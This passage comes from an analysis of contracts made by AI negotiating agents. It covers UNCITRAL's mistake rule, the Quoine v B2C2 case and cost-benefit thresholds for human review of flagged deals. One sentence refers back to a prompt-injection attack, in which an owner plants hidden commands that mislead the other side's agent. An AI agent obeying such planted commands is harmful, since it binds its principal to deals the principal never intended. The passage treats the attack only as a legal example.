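Suppose the supplier's minimum price for the filters is 3.70, but its agent misplaces a decimal point and sells them at 0.39. A buyer with another offer at 3.90 can hardly claim to have believed the supplier meant it. If the agent instead sells at 3.60, the supplier also loses money, but the sale stands because the buyer can't see the supplier's minimum and has no reason to suspect a mistake. Article 8 can therefore protect a principal from an absurd deal, but rarely from an ordinary bad one. It would probably also protect the victims of the prompt injection described earlier, since an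 owner who plants hidden commands knows the other side doesn't expect them.

A careless principal could have difficulty meeting the first condition. UNCITRAL says in its guide that information the principal had about how its system works may be relevant to what it could reasonably have expected. A firm that chooses a model with a record of signing loss-making contracts may struggle to argue that another such contract was unexpected.

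The second condition is hard to apply when the other party is also using a program, because a program doesn't know anything in the legal sense. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and the circumstances in which the party deployed it, but eventually left the question to judges.

Singapore's highest court had already faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act contains a rule like article 5, so the absence of human review didn't invalidate the contracts. The dispute was over whether a mistake made them void. In 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off market data, and B2C2's trading program sold ether at a fallback price about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. At common law in Singapore, one side's mistake about the terms makes a contract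 void only if the other side actually knew of it. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended, mainly when he wrote the program. He hadn't expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its own agreement by reversing the trades.

That reasoning relied on the programs being deterministic. A language model can respond differently to the same message, and the person who wrote its prompt may have foreseen very little of what it would do. Article 8 is also more generous to the mistaken party than the common-law rule, because it covers what the other side ought to have known. A price 250 times the market rate might well meet that condition.

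Firms don't have to wait for courts to settle this, because article 8 applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise. Two firms could agree, for example, that either may cancel a sale priced more than 30% away from a published index. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for automated contracts between businesses, developed in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

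### Which deals should a person review?

Courts will enforce most bad deals, so a firm has to catch them before acceptance. It can't afford to have a person read every contract, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to review.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 contracts awaiting acceptance, and an automatic check that flags 95% of bad deals but also 5% of good ones. These error rates are assumptions. For the share of bad deals, we can take the rates of loss-making contracts in the supply-chain experiment, which were 19.2% for the baseline models and 0.6% for the mid-tier ones. If *p* is the share of bad deals, the share of flags that are correct is

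q = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

With the weaker models, 192 contracts are bad. The check flags 182.4 of these on average, along with 40.4 of the 808 good ones, so about 82% of its flags are correct. With the better models, only 6 contracts are bad. The check flags 5.7 of these and 49.7 of the 994 good ones, so only about 10% of its flags are correct. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but when bad contracts are rare, most flags fall on good ones.

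Now let *c* be the cost of one review and *L* the average loss from a bad deal. If the reviewer always recognises a bad deal and stops it, reviewing a flagged contract saves qL on average. It therefore pays when

qL > c, or equivalently L > c/q.

The same reasoning applies to contracts the check didn't flag, except that a much smaller share of them are bad deals. The table assumes a review costs $60.

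| | 19.2% bad deals | 0.6% bad deals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged contracts | 222.8 | 55.4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 10% |
| Bad deals that the check misses | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| Reviewing a flagged contract pays if a bad deal loses more than | $73 | $583 |
| Reviewing an unflagged contract pays if a bad deal loses more than | about $4,900 | about $189,000 |

If each bad deal loses $500, a firm with the weaker models would lose $96,000 without any review. Reviewing only the flagged contracts cuts the total to about $18,200, including the cost of the reviews and the bad deals that get through. For the firm with the better models, the same policy costs $3,474, more than the $3,000 it would lose without review.

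Reviewers make mistakes too. If they stop only 70% of the bad deals they see, the two thresholds for flagged contracts rise to $105 and $833. Reviewers may also catch fewer bad deals when most flags are false, because a manager who finds nothing wrong with nine out of ten flagged contracts will be tempted to approve them without reading them. Ryan Galluzzo, of the US standards agency NIST, warned of a similar problem, "consent exhaustion", at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

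A firm with good agents gains more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few bad deals. If 0.6% of deals are bad, a check that caught all of them would lower the threshold only from $583 to $557, while cutting false alarms from 5% of good deals to 1% would lower it to $165.

Some firms could skip the reviewer and block every flagged deal automatically. With the weaker models, blocking is worthwhile if a bad deal loses at least a quarter of what a good one earns. With the better models, it would block about nine good deals for every bad one, so a bad deal would have to lose nearly nine times what a good one earns for blocking to be worthwhile.

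The rates also depend on which checks the contracts have already been through. Liang and Xu left out approval layers and cost databases to see how the models behave on their own. A firm that first runs an exact profit check will remove most of the loss-making contracts. The bad deals that remain are rarer and harder to recognise, so a larger share of the later flags will be false.

### Delay and contract value

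A contract that waits for a reviewer may arrive too late, or the supplier may sell to someone else. If waiting costs $40 on average, a review costs $100 in total instead of $60, and the thresholds for flagged contracts rise from $73 to $122 and from $583 to $972.

A firm can reduce the delay by reviewing only the final terms instead of every offer. It can also negotiate a right to cancel within, say, 24 hours, and review the deal after acceptance. The supplier may charge for this right, and it doesn't help with digital services that the buyer consumes immediately.

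Slow approval doesn't have to weaken the agent's bargaining position. Liang and Xu distinguish how much the principal actually loses by waiting from the level of patience the principal writes into the agent's prompt. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where both sides knew the stated levels, these levels explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the agents divided the surplus. A firm that takes a day to approve a contract could therefore prompt its agent to bargain patiently, although the best level of patience to state varied by role and model.

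The loss from a bad deal usually grows with the size of the contract, so firms set approval limits by contract value. Suppose a bad deal loses 10% of the contract's value, and waiting costs nothing. With the better models, the firm should review flagged contracts worth more than about $5,800, and all contracts, flagged or not, worth more than about $1.9 million. With the weaker models, these limits are about $730 and $49,000. A single approval limit for all agents will be too strict for some and too lax for others. The limit should apply to the running total with each supplier, so that nobody can avoid review by splitting an order.

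These limits all depend on an estimate of how many deals are bad, which new users lack. Pactum suggests starting with a pilot of around 150 negotiations. If a firm reviews all 150 contracts and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad deals could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, 28% of flags would be correct, and reviewing flagged contracts would pay for itself above about $2,100 instead of $5,800. After a clean pilot, a firm should start with the lower limit and raise it as it gathers more evidence.
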